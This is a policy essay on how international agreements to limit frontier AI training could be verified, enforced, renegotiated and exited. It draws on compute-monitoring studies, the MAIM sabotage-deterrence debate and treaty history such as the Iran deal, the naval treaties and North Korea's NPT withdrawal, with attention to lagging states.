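A hidden site would need fewer chips or less time to break a low cap on training compute than a high one. One of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training runs above 10²⁵ operations. A site with 10,000 H100s could reach that in about a month if each chip sustained 400 trillion operations a second. Two other proposals would set the limit at 10²⁷. The same site would need almost eight years to reach that, while a site with 100,000 chips would need just under ten months. A higher cap is easier to police, but it also permits more dangerous models, and members would have to lower it as algorithms improved.

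If inspectors also track every new chip from the factory onward, the search for hidden sites has to succeed only once, when the agreement starts. Because China makes some of its own chips, inspectors would need access to factories there as well as in Taiwan and South Korea.

### Tests on working chips

Researchers have recently started testing whether inspectors could tell what a declared data centre is doing without looking at its code. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a probe to the power supply of a single H200 and recorded the current while the chip answered queries or sat idle. A program then flagged any current that did not resemble these recordings. It caught all 188 episodes of training Kimpson had hidden among permitted work, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in nearly nine hours.

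An operator could defeat the method by running some training while inspectors record what permitted work looks like. After 90 seconds of training were added to 28 minutes of the recordings used to set the alarm threshold, the detector could no longer detect one form of hidden training, and no alarm revealed the problem. Inspectors would have to control the recordings closely and test the detector regularly with several kinds of known training.

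In two other 2026 studies that Kimpson describes, a program learned from examples to recognise training. It was right 97 or 98 per cent of the time in ordinary conditions, but its detection rate fell to 43 per cent when training was disguised in one unfamiliar way. None of this shows whether detection would work across tens of thousands of chips. Kimpson also did not test an operator who kept adjusting the disguise to beat the detector, as a determined government would.

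Other work focuses on the network. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that captures a cluster's traffic for later checking, without relying on a processor that both sides must trust. The engineering company Amodo is building a pilot on one rack of H200s that taps the network and recomputes some of the work. According to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the start-up Lucid Computing is letting a government-funded team attack its test system and publish the results, including failures. Amodo has a commercial interest in this field, but published failures would still be useful evidence.

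According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, workshop participants judged that developers could already prove which version of a model they are running. That would help a lagging state check that a leader had not swapped a restricted model for an unrestricted one, though only on computers the lagging state could inspect.

Meters inside the chips could provide stronger evidence but would take much longer to put in place. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) grades 20 hardware mechanisms and finds that those most useful for treaties are the least mature. A secure meter that counts a chip's operations would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. A lagging state that waited for such meters before signing might be too far behind by then to get good terms.

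*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford study, gives a more optimistic assessment of data centres, saying verification there could be possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort. It predicts severe political obstacles to inspecting AI in weapons. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) proposes equipment that governments could quickly add to existing data centres, so they would not have to wait for new chips.

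An agreement signed soon would have to combine imperfect detection methods. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that this can be enough, since inspectors only have to make evasion very likely to fail or too small to matter. If three independent methods each have a 0.4 chance of catching a violation in time, their combined chance is 0.78, just enough when complying is worth 30. The true figure would be lower, because a well-hidden site could escape all three for the same reason. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical methods until research on those methods makes substantial progress. Staff could report violations before then, although an engineer who told foreigners about a secret government project would risk prosecution for espionage in either country.

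### What inspection costs the lagging state

Inspection gives a lagging state information about its rival, but it also reveals the lagging state's own secrets. The leader has more valuable algorithms to lose, but a lagging state may worry more about revealing where its data centres are, how well its domestically made chips work and which foreign parts it cannot replace, because the leader could use this to tighten export controls or plan sabotage. Chinese officials will know that American intelligence used UN weapons inspections in Iraq in the 1990s to listen in on Iraqi communications.

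Suppose a new right of inspection would expose some of the lagging state's secrets, reducing the value of complying from 30 to 25. The chance of catching it needed to deter cheating then rises from 0.78 to 0.83. If the inspections raise the actual chance by less than that increase, they make cheating more attractive relative to complying.

Software can reduce the exposure because, unlike a human inspector, it can delete everything except the result. Lawfare describes a demonstration in which the non-profit OpenMined, Britain's AI Security Institute and the AI developer Anthropic inspected a piece of code together, then ran it on private data from more than one organisation without revealing the data to the others. The Oxford study goes further and proposes building a data centre that both sides have checked, where inspectors could run such tests. These methods protect models and data better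 than they protect a data centre's location, which inspectors have to know before they can attach anything to it.

### Rules built into AI chips

Some researchers propose using the chips' own hardware to report or prevent violations. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) examines a small extra processor, sealed in a tamper-resistant case with each AI chip. In a verification agreement, this processor records what the chip does so that other states can check that activity. In what the paper calls a ruleset agreement, it also blocks forbidden work.

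Their game compares how much each kind of agreement would help the first state to defect. Cooperation is worth 1, while losing the race and suffering a catastrophe are both worth 0. Let U be the value of winning, r the probability that a race ends in catastrophe and p the chance that the first defector wins if it does not. Neither side gains by defecting if

U(1 − r)p < 1

With U at 1.5 and r at 0.1, cooperation is stable as long as the first defector's chance of winning is below 0.74. It also follows that no chance of winning would make defection worthwhile if r were above 1 − 1/U, which is a third in this example. (Aarne and Petrie give that threshold as 1/U, which does not follow from their inequality.)

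Defecting first gains a state less under a verification agreement than under a ruleset agreement. With verification, the other side soon detects the violation and can respond with its own unrestricted chips, so the first defector's chance of winning stays near 0.5. A ruleset agreement blocks most cheating, but a state that found a way around the rules could race ahead while its rival's chips were still restricted, and its chance of winning could be much higher.

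The drawback of a verification agreement is that both sides keep many chips, which they could switch to forbidden work as soon as the agreement collapsed. The race that followed might be more dangerous than if there had never been an agreement. Fear of such a race could help hold the agreement together, but it would be a poor substitute for a slower breakout.

The game starts both states with equal chances of winning, but a leader would have a better chance than a lagging state. If the leader would win 80 per cent of the races it started, defecting would be worth 1.08 to it, and it would need slightly better terms to stay. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the lagging state could offer concessions. A lagging state with a 30 per cent chance of winning would expect only about 0.4 from defecting, so in this game the leader is harder to keep in the agreement. This assumes that defeat is no better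 than catastrophe. Aarne and Petrie accept that governments would probably prefer defeat, which makes defection somewhat more tempting.

Enforcing rules in hardware also creates new kinds of leverage. If several governments had to approve each update, one that had secretly removed the restrictions on its own chips could disable everyone else's by withholding approval. To prevent this, Aarne and Petrie would let some of the approvers, perhaps only one, extend the existing rules. They also suggest guarding against hidden backdoors by putting two processors in each device, one made by each bloc, and locking the device if their outputs differ. Most middle powers would belong to neither bloc and would have to trust the two not to collude.

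### Penalties

Studies of verification usually stop once somebody has found a violation. Koopmanschap and Barten, for example, do not specify what response should follow.

Graduated sanctions are a natural starting point. They might range from a public warning for a late declaration, to a suspension of chip deliveries for a blocked inspection, to an end to most technology trade for a proven secret training run. When evidence is uncertain, governments are more willing to impose a small penalty than a drastic one, and an honest mistake need not destroy the agreement. But escalation takes time, and if each of four steps takes two months, an eight-month project finishes before the harshest penalty arrives. A state that refuses inspectors entry to a large data centre should therefore face a serious penalty at once. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors can already presume a violation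 when a state refuses to cooperate.

Suspending online access or rented computing power is quicker, because the other members only have to stop providing them. This works best against a state that receives a lot of either, so it threatens lagging states much more than the leader.

How each state would fare after being caught cheating could matter more than any improvement in inspection. Suppose complying is worth 50 to both the leading and the lagging state, but getting caught would leave the lagging state with 10 and the leader with 60. Better inspections can deter the lagging state, but the leader gains by cheating even if it is certain to get caught, so only better terms or a heavier penalty would keep it in the agreement.

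### The Iran nuclear deal

Iran accepted strict limits on its nuclear programme in 2015 in a deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. It gave up most of its enriched uranium and removed about two-thirds of its centrifuges in return for relief from sanctions. American officials estimated that Iran would have needed two or three months to produce enough uranium for a bomb before the deal, and about a year under it.

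The deal also had an unusual way of punishing Iran, which diplomats called the snapback. If one of the other parties reported a serious violation to the UN Security Council, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Russia and China could not use their vetoes to protect Iran.

The United States left first, in May 2018, when President Trump withdrew and restored American sanctions, although international inspectors had repeatedly found Iran within the main limits. The deal contained no comparable penalty for the United States. European governments tried to maintain trade with Iran, but many large companies left for fear of losing the American market. Iran kept to the limits for about another year, then exceeded them in stages. By 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade.

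Britain, France and Germany triggered the snapback in August 2025, two months after Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. Resolutions to prevent or delay it failed in the Security Council, and the sanctions returned in September. Russia and China said the move had no legal force.

The snapback got around the veto and took 30 days, whereas the Council took fifteen months to impose its first sanctions on Iran. But someone still had to decide to use it, and the Europeans waited six years after Iran began exceeding the limits. The threat also made compliance less valuable to Iran, since few companies want to build a factory in a country that could come under sanctions within a month.

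A lagging state would want an AI snapback, or automatic penalty, to apply to the leader as well as to itself. If the leader broke the agreement, middle powers could, without a vote, start selling the lagging state the chip-making equipment they had promised. Being released from its own promises, Iran's main remedy in 2018, would not be enough for a state that had already given up years of frontier research.

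### Why ambitious agreements need more enforcement

States comply with most treaties most of the time, and some scholars conclude that punishment is rarely necessary. Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued in the 1990s that most violations come from ambiguous rules or a lack of capacity to comply, and that governments can fix these problems by talking and helping one another.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996) that states may comply because most treaties require little of them. They measured an agreement's depth by how far it moves states from what they would have done without it. A deeper agreement offers larger gains from cooperation, but usually also larger gains from cheating while others comply. It therefore needs stronger enforcement.

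In a shallow AI agreement, complying might be worth 50 to a state, cheating successfully 60 and getting caught 10. A 20 per cent chance of getting caught is then enough to deter cheating. A deeper agreement might raise the value of complying to 60 and of successful cheating to 150. Everyone is better off if it holds, but if getting caught is still worth 10, the required chance rises to 64 per cent. If the chance stayed at 20 per cent, the penalty would have to leave a caught cheat with a loss of 300.

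By this argument, even if the United States and China always alerted each other to incidents, that would be weak evidence that they would comply with a cap on training. Talking and technical help can still be useful when a government breaks a complicated rule by accident, but a secret data centre is unlikely to be an accident.

### Enforcement by threat of sabotage

If nobody will punish a great power for violating an agreement, its rivals may try to stop the violation themselves. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed a deterrence regime called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. They define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They argue that if one state were about to control it alone, rivals would fear for their survival and act to disable the project. A passage quoted in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence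 Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes rivals responding to an "aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance" with "preventive sabotage".

States could start with cyberattacks on rivals' training runs and escalate to missile strikes on data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues consider this the default outcome of a race and want to make it less volatile. They recommend that states discuss what would provoke an attack, build data centres away from cities, and develop ways to inspect one another's projects, including with AI.

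Despite the similar name, this threat differs from mutual assured destruction in its timing. A nuclear power deters an attack because it can retaliate afterwards. A state that has lost the race for superintelligence might be unable to retaliate, so it has to act beforehand. In Tan's model, with the numbers used earlier, each state races for any AGI worth more than 20, because waiting means losing to its rival. In a nuclear standoff, waiting is safe, so a state would strike first only if doing so were worth more than 220. Raising the damage from a catastrophe to 400 raises the nuclear threshold to 420 but leaves the AGI threshold at 20.

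If sabotage works, it lowers W, because even a violator that doesn't mind sanctions loses the project. But somebody has to notice the project in time, and AI Frontiers doubts that spies could. They can count chips and data centres, but progress also depends on algorithms. In January 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek surprised American officials with a model that had cost much less to train than its American rivals. Development is also spread over many laboratories and could speed up suddenly. A state might miss a breakthrough or sabotage a harmless cloud service. Spying for signs of danger could also look like stealing the technology, and might turn into it.

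The critics also question whether the threat is credible. In *Refining MAIM*, MIRI, a research institute that favours an international halt to superintelligence, doubts that sabotage could reliably stop progress and calls the proposed red lines unclear and impossible to monitor. A leader could expand its training runs so gradually that no single step seemed worth a war. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND add that a state loses its programme whether it stops voluntarily or suffers an attack, so it may as well continue and hope the attack fails.

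Attacking data centres also risks escalation. American data centres serve hospitals, banks and the armed forces, so the US government might treat an attack on them as an attack on the country. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that someone could always fail to understand what is forbidden, and that better hardware and algorithms would make such a regime temporary. It adds that an unrestrained race also raises the risk of escalation.

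### The September 2025 reply

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answered that most of these dangers come from the race itself. They argue that states would spy on and sabotage each other even if nobody had proposed MAIM, so discussing the limits in advance is better. They name one red line, a project in which AI systems develop their successors without human researchers. They say that in most projections such a project would take months or years to reach superintelligence, which would leave time to disrupt it.

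They also think deterrence can tolerate some ambiguity. The United States has never said exactly which cyberattacks would bring a nuclear response, and no rival has taken down its power grid. A minor act of sabotage could show that a project had crossed a line. A state that kept racing would have to spend heavily to protect its data centres, which would slow it down and reveal its intentions.

The reply deals well with the claim that deterrence needs precise rules, but it is less convincing on the risk of mistakes. Poor information is dangerous in any race, but governments that have made sabotage a standing policy will have plans ready and may use them sooner. The victim of a minor attack can also misread it, especially without knowing who carried it out. Hendrycks and Khoja say MAIM doesn't depend on identifying the attacker, which may be true of stopping a project but not of negotiating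 afterwards.

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, estimates a 70 per cent chance that China will expect American superintelligence to disempower it. If it does, Delaney sees a 60 per cent chance that China will delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and then a 60 per cent chance that Washington will back down rather than risk a world war. Together, these estimates give MAIM about a 25 per cent chance of working as described. They are one analyst's judgements, but they illustrate how many conditions MAIM depends on.

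Hendrycks and Khoja's best argument may be that the threat of sabotage gives rivals a reason to accept inspection. A leading state that could prove its data centres were doing only permitted work would be less likely to have them sabotaged. The threat would then support an agreement instead of replacing it, much as the fear of nuclear war supported arms control.

### Whom the threat protects

China is the lagging state that MAIM would help most. It has skilled hackers and good intelligence on American companies, and its nuclear weapons discourage massive retaliation. MAIM would protect China less if American AI became better at defending networks or if training moved to hardened sites. Supporters of MAIM want the leader to avoid some kinds of hardening so that rivals could still sabotage its projects. This would be a real concession to China, but Washington would be reluctant to make it because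 poorly protected data centres are also easier to steal from.

Lagging states also face the threat of sabotage. If China came close to overtaking the United States, American officials could use the same reasoning to justify sabotaging Chinese data centres, and they would probably have better tools for doing so.

Russia could carry out sabotage and has less to lose in AI than China does, which Delaney thinks may give it a stronger motive. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that countries like Russia might prefer outright war if they lost hope of disrupting or copying a rival's work, though war over AI still looks unlikely.

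Most middle powers could not disable an American or Chinese AI project, and could not safely risk retaliation if they tried. They would benefit if China and the United States held each other back, but they would have no say in when either attacked. Countries that host data centres might be worse off than with no deterrence. American saboteurs could much more safely attack a site in Malaysia that trained models for a Chinese company than one in China.

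## Renegotiation and withdrawal when the balance of power changes

An agreement's terms reflect how strong each side was when it signed. If one side later grows stronger, it may be able to do better by leaving. Penalties and threats of sabotage make the agreement harder to break, but they don't update its terms.

Suppose an agreement divides gains of 100 a year, 35 to the lagging state and 65 to the leader. Leaving would be worth 30 a year to the lagging state and 55 to the leader, because a race would waste the other 15. Now suppose the lagging state catches up, and each year the value of leaving rises by 3 for it and falls by 3 for the leader. After two years the lagging state would get 36 by leaving, more than the agreement gives it. If the lagging state instead falls behind at the same rate, after four years the leader would get 67 by leaving, more than its 65 under the agreement.

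Renegotiating could prevent either withdrawal, because a race would still waste 15. If the lagging state has been catching up for two years, any share for it between 36 and 51 would leave both states better off than a race. If it has been falling behind for four years, the range is 18 to 33. But the two states would have to agree on the new terms in time, and one would have to accept less than it gets now.

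### Why former enemies fight again

Werner (1999), in *The Precarious Nature of Peace*, proposed that states that have made peace may go back to war because one side has grown stronger and expects to get better terms by fighting again. Survival analysis of wars between states since 1816 supported this explanation over two others, that the first war had left the dispute unresolved and that nobody was enforcing the settlement. Peace was more likely to break down when the balance of power between the former enemies had shifted since the war.

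The result does not prove that shifts in power cause new wars. A government that has already decided to overturn a settlement will usually build up its forces first, as Germany's did in the 1930s. The shift then comes before the war without being the original reason for it.

Werner and Yuen likewise argue that monitoring and penalties are often inadequate once one side believes another war would bring it better terms. But Fortna disagrees with Lo and colleagues about how much strong ceasefire agreements help.

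In an AI race, the balance of power could shift within months, and a dissatisfied state could begin a secret training run instead of going to war. Fixed terms would therefore probably cause trouble sooner than they did in Werner's cases.

### The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930

After the First World War, Britain, the United States and Japan were starting a battleship race that none of them could easily afford. Japan's government was spending about a third of its budget on the navy. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Britain and the United States each accepted a limit of 525,000 tons of battleships and battlecruisers. Japan's limit was 315,000 tons, which made the ratio 5:5:3. France and Italy accepted 175,000 tons each.

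Japan's naval staff had wanted 70 per cent of the American tonnage instead of 60. They believed that a fleet crossing the Pacific to attack Japan would need to be at least one and a half times as large as the defending fleet. The American fleet would be 1.43 times the size of Japan's at 70 per cent and 1.67 times at 60 per cent. American codebreakers had read Tokyo's instructions to its delegates, so the negotiators knew that Japan would settle for 60.

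Japan got a good deal in return. The United States and Britain promised not to build new fortified bases in much of the western Pacific, including the Philippines, Guam and Hong Kong, so an American fleet would have to fight far from its main dockyards. The United States also gave up a building programme that would probably have left Japan with well under 60 per cent of American tonnage. Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister who led the Japanese delegation, had concluded that Japan could not win a naval race against a much richer country.

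The London Naval Treaty of 1930 extended the limits to smaller warships. Japan accepted about 60 per cent of the American tonnage in heavy cruisers, 70 per cent in light cruisers and destroyers, and equality in submarines. The United States agreed to delay its last few heavy cruisers, which in practice would keep Japan near 70 per cent in that class until 1936.

By then many naval officers saw the ratios as a humiliation. Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi accepted the London terms over the naval staff's objections, and opponents accused the government of usurping the emperor's command of the armed forces. A nationalist shot Hamaguchi that November, and he died the following year. Naval officers murdered another prime minister, Inukai Tsuyoshi, in 1932. Over the next two years, the navy forced out most of the senior officers who had supported the treaties.

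In 1934 Japan demanded the same upper limit on its fleet as Britain and the United States, which refused. The Washington treaty allowed any member to end it for everyone from the end of 1936 by giving two years' notice, and Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934. Japan walked out of another conference in London in January 1936, and the limits on its fleet lapsed at the end of that year.

### Resentment or new aims?

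The resentment in Japan had existed since 1922, yet Japan had stayed in the treaties for more than a decade. Its aims changed more suddenly. In September 1931 the Japanese army seized Manchuria, in north-eastern China, and the United States refused to recognise the conquest. A fleet 60 per cent as large as the American one might be enough to defend Japan, but a government planning to expand in China also wanted to deter the United States from interfering.

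The change of aims therefore explains the timing better, though resentment probably explains why compromise was so difficult. Resentment had discredited the officers most likely to accept a modest improvement in the ratio, and it made equality the only demand the remaining leaders could easily defend at home. An offer of 70 per cent in all classes might have satisfied much of the navy in 1930, but probably not in 1934.

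Werner's explanation only partly fits this case, because Japan left the treaties even though it wasn't strong enough to win an arms race. In 1934 Congress authorised the US Navy to build up to the treaty limits, and in 1940 it approved a far larger expansion. By 1941 Japanese planners expected their fleet to fall from about 70 per cent of American strength to about 30 per cent by 1944, which strengthened the case in Tokyo for attacking in 1941. The treaties had restrained the United States more than Japan's leaders admitted, because it had the most unused capacity to build.

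China might make the same mistake about a cap on training compute. If the United States could build data centres much faster than China, an equal cap would restrain the United States more, even if Chinese officials saw it mainly as a limit on China.

### North Korea's exit from the Non-Proliferation Treaty

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 at the urging of the Soviet Union, which promised it nuclear power stations but never delivered them. As a member it could also ask the International Atomic Energy Agency for technical help. Inspectors started work in 1992 and soon found signs that the country had produced more plutonium than it had declared.

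The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty allows a member to withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must explain these events and give three months' notice to the other members and the UN Security Council. North Korea gave notice in March 1993, then suspended it one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect. In 1994 the United States promised North Korea two reactors and 500,000 tons of fuel oil a year in return for freezing its plutonium programme. North Korea had gained much more by threatening to leave than it had from eight years as a member.

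In late 2002 the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, and the oil deliveries stopped. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty the next day, because it had already served all but one day of its notice in 1993.

Critics replied that suspending the notice had cancelled it, so North Korea owed the other members a new one. Some also argued that a state should not be able to escape the consequences of a violation by leaving. Finke notes that many members still do not recognise the withdrawal. At a treaty meeting in 2003, the chairman avoided a vote on North Korea's status by keeping its nameplate himself. The dispute had little practical effect, because a new notice period would have ended in April 2003 and North Korea did not test a nuclear weapon until October 2006.

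North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty with its reactor, its trained staff and spent fuel containing enough plutonium for several bombs. In 2009 the Security Council affirmed that states remain responsible for violations they committed before withdrawing, and encouraged suppliers to reserve the right to take back nuclear equipment. An AI agreement could include a similar rule for chips, but nobody can take back knowledge of how to train a model.

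### Fixed terms and regular reviews

States can reduce the need to leave an agreement by agreeing in advance to renegotiate it. The International Coffee Agreement of 1962 gave each exporting country a quota, which also determined its voting power. Brazil and Colombia wanted to preserve their dominance, while African countries, whose production was growing quickly, wanted room to expand. They could all accept the quotas because the agreement was temporary. Members redistributed the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2 to 30.8 per cent.

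In *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, Koremenos (2019) uses this case to argue that a fixed term can make a promise more credible. A government that would probably break a permanent agreement once circumstances changed may have good reason to keep a short one until it ends. An unlimited term can also be a sign that a treaty's members have promised very little, as Koremenos argues of some human rights treaties.

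Koremenos tested the argument on 234 randomly selected agreements from 1925 to 2004, more than half of which had a fixed term. Fixed terms were more common where states were very uncertain about how the benefits would change. Koremenos's *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (2005) found that they were more likely when states were risk-averse and less likely when fixed terms were costly. These results show when governments choose fixed terms, but they are weaker evidence that such terms make cooperation last. *Uncertainty, Context, and the Duration of International Agreements* adds that existing treaties and institutions also influence the choice.

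Uncertainty about AI is very high, which favours a short term for agreements. But Koremenos's *Loosening the Ties that Bind* argues that random variation in results makes renegotiation less useful. If a Chinese model unexpectedly matches an American one, officials may not know whether China has caught up, copied the model or done unusually well on a few tests. They could revise the terms to fit a change that had not happened.

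Coffee quotas were also safer to renegotiate than shares of computing power would be. Brazil could lose eight percentage points of the quota and still be able to defend the rest, but a state with a smaller share of computing power could be less able to resist the next reduction. In the ten-year example, the lagging state attacked because it expected the leader to rewrite the terms in year two, and a review clause would give the leader a fixed date for doing so.

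Reviews also do little for a state that has no leverage when they take place. The NPT originally had a 25-year term, partly because West Germany and Italy opposed an unlimited one. In 1995 its members extended it indefinitely and strengthened the review conferences they hold every five years. States without nuclear weapons can use these conferences to complain about slow disarmament, but they can no longer threaten to let the treaty expire. The 2015 and 2022 conferences ended without an agreed final document.

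### How easy it should be to leave

Helfer (2013), in *Flexibility in International Agreements*, explains that withdrawal clauses make joining more attractive by letting a state revise or abandon its commitments if the benefits are smaller than it expected. But a member may most want to leave when its departure would do the others the most harm.

Suppose a lagging state has a 70 per cent chance of gaining 40 from an agreement and a 30 per cent chance that events turn against it, in which case it would lose 120 by staying. The leader gains 40 if the lagging state stays and loses 100 if it leaves without warning. With a long notice period, the lagging state would lose 30 by leaving, but the leader would lose only 40 because it would have time to prepare.

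| Rule on leaving | Expected value to the lagging state | Expected value to the leader | Who would sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exit | −8 | 40 | Only the leader |
| Exit without notice | 28 | −2 | Only the lagging state |
| Exit with long notice | 19 | 16 | Both |

*How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) applies the same reasoning to environmental treaties. A right to leave protects a state if others quit or conditions change, and a long notice period protects it from another state's sudden departure. But in the model in *International Agreements, Economic Sovereignty and Exit*, the possibility of exit makes it best for states to cooperate less deeply at first. In an AI agreement, this might mean starting with a looser cap.

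States that expect to grow stronger can often bargain for an easier exit. *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* analyses the concessions that others make to bring a rising state into an agreement, such as withdrawal clauses and expiry dates. It also helps explain why weak agreements often become stricter. China might therefore accept a cap it could soon leave, then agree to tighter terms once it had seen the United States comply.

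Even without a withdrawal clause, a state can sometimes legally leave a treaty after a fundamental change in circumstances, under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Finke thinks this might apply if a country outside an AI agreement gained a realistic chance of overtaking its members. But the parties must not have foreseen the change, and negotiators of an AI treaty could hardly claim that they had never considered being overtaken.

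### Finke's plan for relaxing the limits

An agreement that limits AI needs a way to loosen the limits when the danger falls. Finke calls the requirement for raising the compute cap a relaxation condition. It should track the level of risk, be easy to verify, leave governments enough control over their own policy, and preferably have worked in an earlier treaty. Finke ranks accuracy about the risk first, then national control, and finds no condition that does well on all four criteria.

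A fixed date for ending the cap is easy to verify but has little to do with whether AI has become safer, and developers could spend the last months preparing to race. A council of experts could judge progress in safety research more accurately, but governments might disagree with its judgement. If the cap ended after a period without AI accidents, someone who wanted to keep it could cause an accident. If it ended when a joint international AI project was created, any country whose participation was essential could block the project.

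Finke therefore recommends postponing the decision. The cap would apply for five years while a new organisation worked out conditions for raising it. These would have to address AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If the members had not agreed on the conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement for two more or let it end. Finke bases the proposal on the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which committed its members to research before they agreed on limits. Finke would impose the limits from the start because AI advances much faster than the ozone layer was thinning.

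This gives the state that gains most from a race a strong position in year five, because it can let the agreement end by refusing every proposal. A leader that has pulled far ahead could demand a higher cap that only it has enough chips to use. A lagging state would be safer if the existing cap continued until the members agreed to change it, as the Washington treaty would have continued after 1936 if nobody had given notice. But a state that was catching up might not sign if its rivals could block a higher cap indefinitely.

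### The four-month notice period

Finke would also let a member withdraw because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice, which matches the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far. If the notice period were longer, an outsider with enough chips might build a data centre and catch up with members while the cap still bound them. Four months is fairly short by past standards, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements that Koremenos and Nau studied.

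The calculation assumes that members cannot predict when an outsider will expand. If they tracked chip sales well, they would get earlier warning and could accept a longer notice period. Faster construction would favour a shorter one.

The calculation also concerns outsiders, whereas a lagging state may worry more about the leader leaving. Let N be the notice period, B the departing state's breakout time once it has left, and R the time the others need to respond. They are safe if

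N + B ≥ R

Suppose the other states have halted frontier research and would need a year to rehire staff and expand their data centres. If the departing state would need eight months to do the same after it leaves, four months' notice gives the others just enough time to be ready when it is. If the leading state would need only four months, it should have to give eight months' notice. Even that would protect the others only if the leading state obeyed the cap and admitted inspectors until it left. States do not always comply for that long. North Korea expelled international inspectors before it announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

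Members could respond to an outsider without leaving the agreement. After Japan abandoned the naval limits, Britain, the United States and France signed a new treaty in 1936 with an "escalator" clause, which let them build larger ships if a country outside the treaty did so. In 1938, when Japan refused to disclose its plans, they used the clause to raise the battleship limit from 35,000 to 45,000 tons. An AI agreement could similarly let all members raise the cap quickly if an outsider came close to it, while requiring much longer notice from a member that wanted to leave.

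Finke would not include a withdrawal clause if every country able to develop frontier AI had signed, and cites the relative success of the Washington treaty in support. That treaty allowed withdrawal, but not before the end of 1936, so it is a better precedent for a fixed term with no early withdrawal than for an agreement that countries can never leave.

### Catching up or falling behind

The same clause can help one lagging state and harm another, depending on which way the gap is moving.

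| Clause | If the lagging state is catching up | If it is falling further behind |
|---|---|---|
| Short fixed term | It can soon ask for more | The leader can soon offer less |
| Long term with no early exit | Its old rank becomes a burden | It keeps terms it won when it was stronger |
| Long notice period | Delays its own departure | Gives it time to respond if the leader leaves |
| Shares that follow measured capability | Its share grows | Its share shrinks as its bargaining power does |
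| Exit for extraordinary events | A useful way out | More useful to the leader |

Tying shares to capability would also give each state a reason to build up its capability before the next measurement. A lagging state could hide progress from inspectors and reveal it just before a review.

A state that is falling behind mainly needs protection against the leader's withdrawal. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting defences against ballistic missiles. By 2001 the Soviet Union had collapsed, Russia was much weaker, and the United States wanted defences that the treaty prohibited. The United States gave six months' notice, citing threats from terrorists and "rogue" states, and withdrew in June 2002. Russia objected but could do little about it, though its large nuclear arsenal kept it from becoming vulnerable immediately. A state that depended on an AI cap for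 its safety might have no comparable protection.

Officials in Beijing cannot be sure which column of the table will apply to China. They might reasonably want reviews that could increase China's share and a minimum that no review could reduce. In the example at the start of this section, if China's minimum were 25 and China fell behind by 3 a year, the leader would still prefer the agreement after six years, when staying would be worth 75 to it and leaving 73. In the seventh year, leaving would be worth 76, so the minimum would hold only if the leader also lost something else by leaving, such as chips it had placed in escrow.

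## How the main proposals treat lagging states

An agreement could give a lagging state more reason to stay by guaranteeing it a minimum share of the gains, requiring the leader to give long notice before leaving, or holding a deposit the leader would hate to lose. The best-known proposals for governing AI internationally include few of these terms. They mostly address other problems, such as the spread of dangerous models or the loss of human control over them. A government deciding whether to sign would still want to know what it gets, what it gives up, what binds the leader, who enforces the rules and what happens if its gap with the leader changes. The answers would be very different for China, for a middle power such as the Netherlands and for a country with no frontier programme.

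Most of these proposals have not been implemented. The main exception is American export controls, which already restrict what other countries can build.

### Non-proliferation with norms of use

Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, base their model on what great powers have accepted before and call it NPT+, after the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A few states would keep the most advanced AI, agree on norms for using it, and stop it from spreading to anyone else. They would compensate the excluded countries with some of its economic benefits, for example by letting them use models online. Members might tell one another about their military doctrines, but nobody would closely inspect their data centres.

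China would get a recognised place in the club and give up almost nothing. But the club has no rule against another member pulling ahead, which is what China has most reason to fear. Emery-Xu and colleagues accept that NPT+ is enough only if the incentive to take risks levels off as the technology improves. This happened with nuclear weapons once the United States and the Soviet Union could each retaliate after any attack, and they could then agree to cut their arsenals. If a better AI model always brings a further advantage, the members will keep racing and the norms won't protect those that fall behind. A limit on training, or some of the restraint measures discussed earlier, would have to come from another proposal.

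A middle power would give up any frontier programme and help to enforce export controls that reduce its companies' sales. In return it might get protection. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that the great powers backed the nuclear treaty with security guarantees, and suggest that an AI treaty might need guarantees as well as payments. Japan and the Netherlands already have American protection, but Indonesia does not.

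Excluded states would try to weaken the rules unless they were well compensated, and companies that wanted to sell to them would help. After the Cold War, the looser Wassenaar Arrangement replaced the strict committee that had controlled Western exports to communist countries. Non-proliferation may therefore need more effort when the danger seems smaller. Great powers also tend to overlook violations by their friends.

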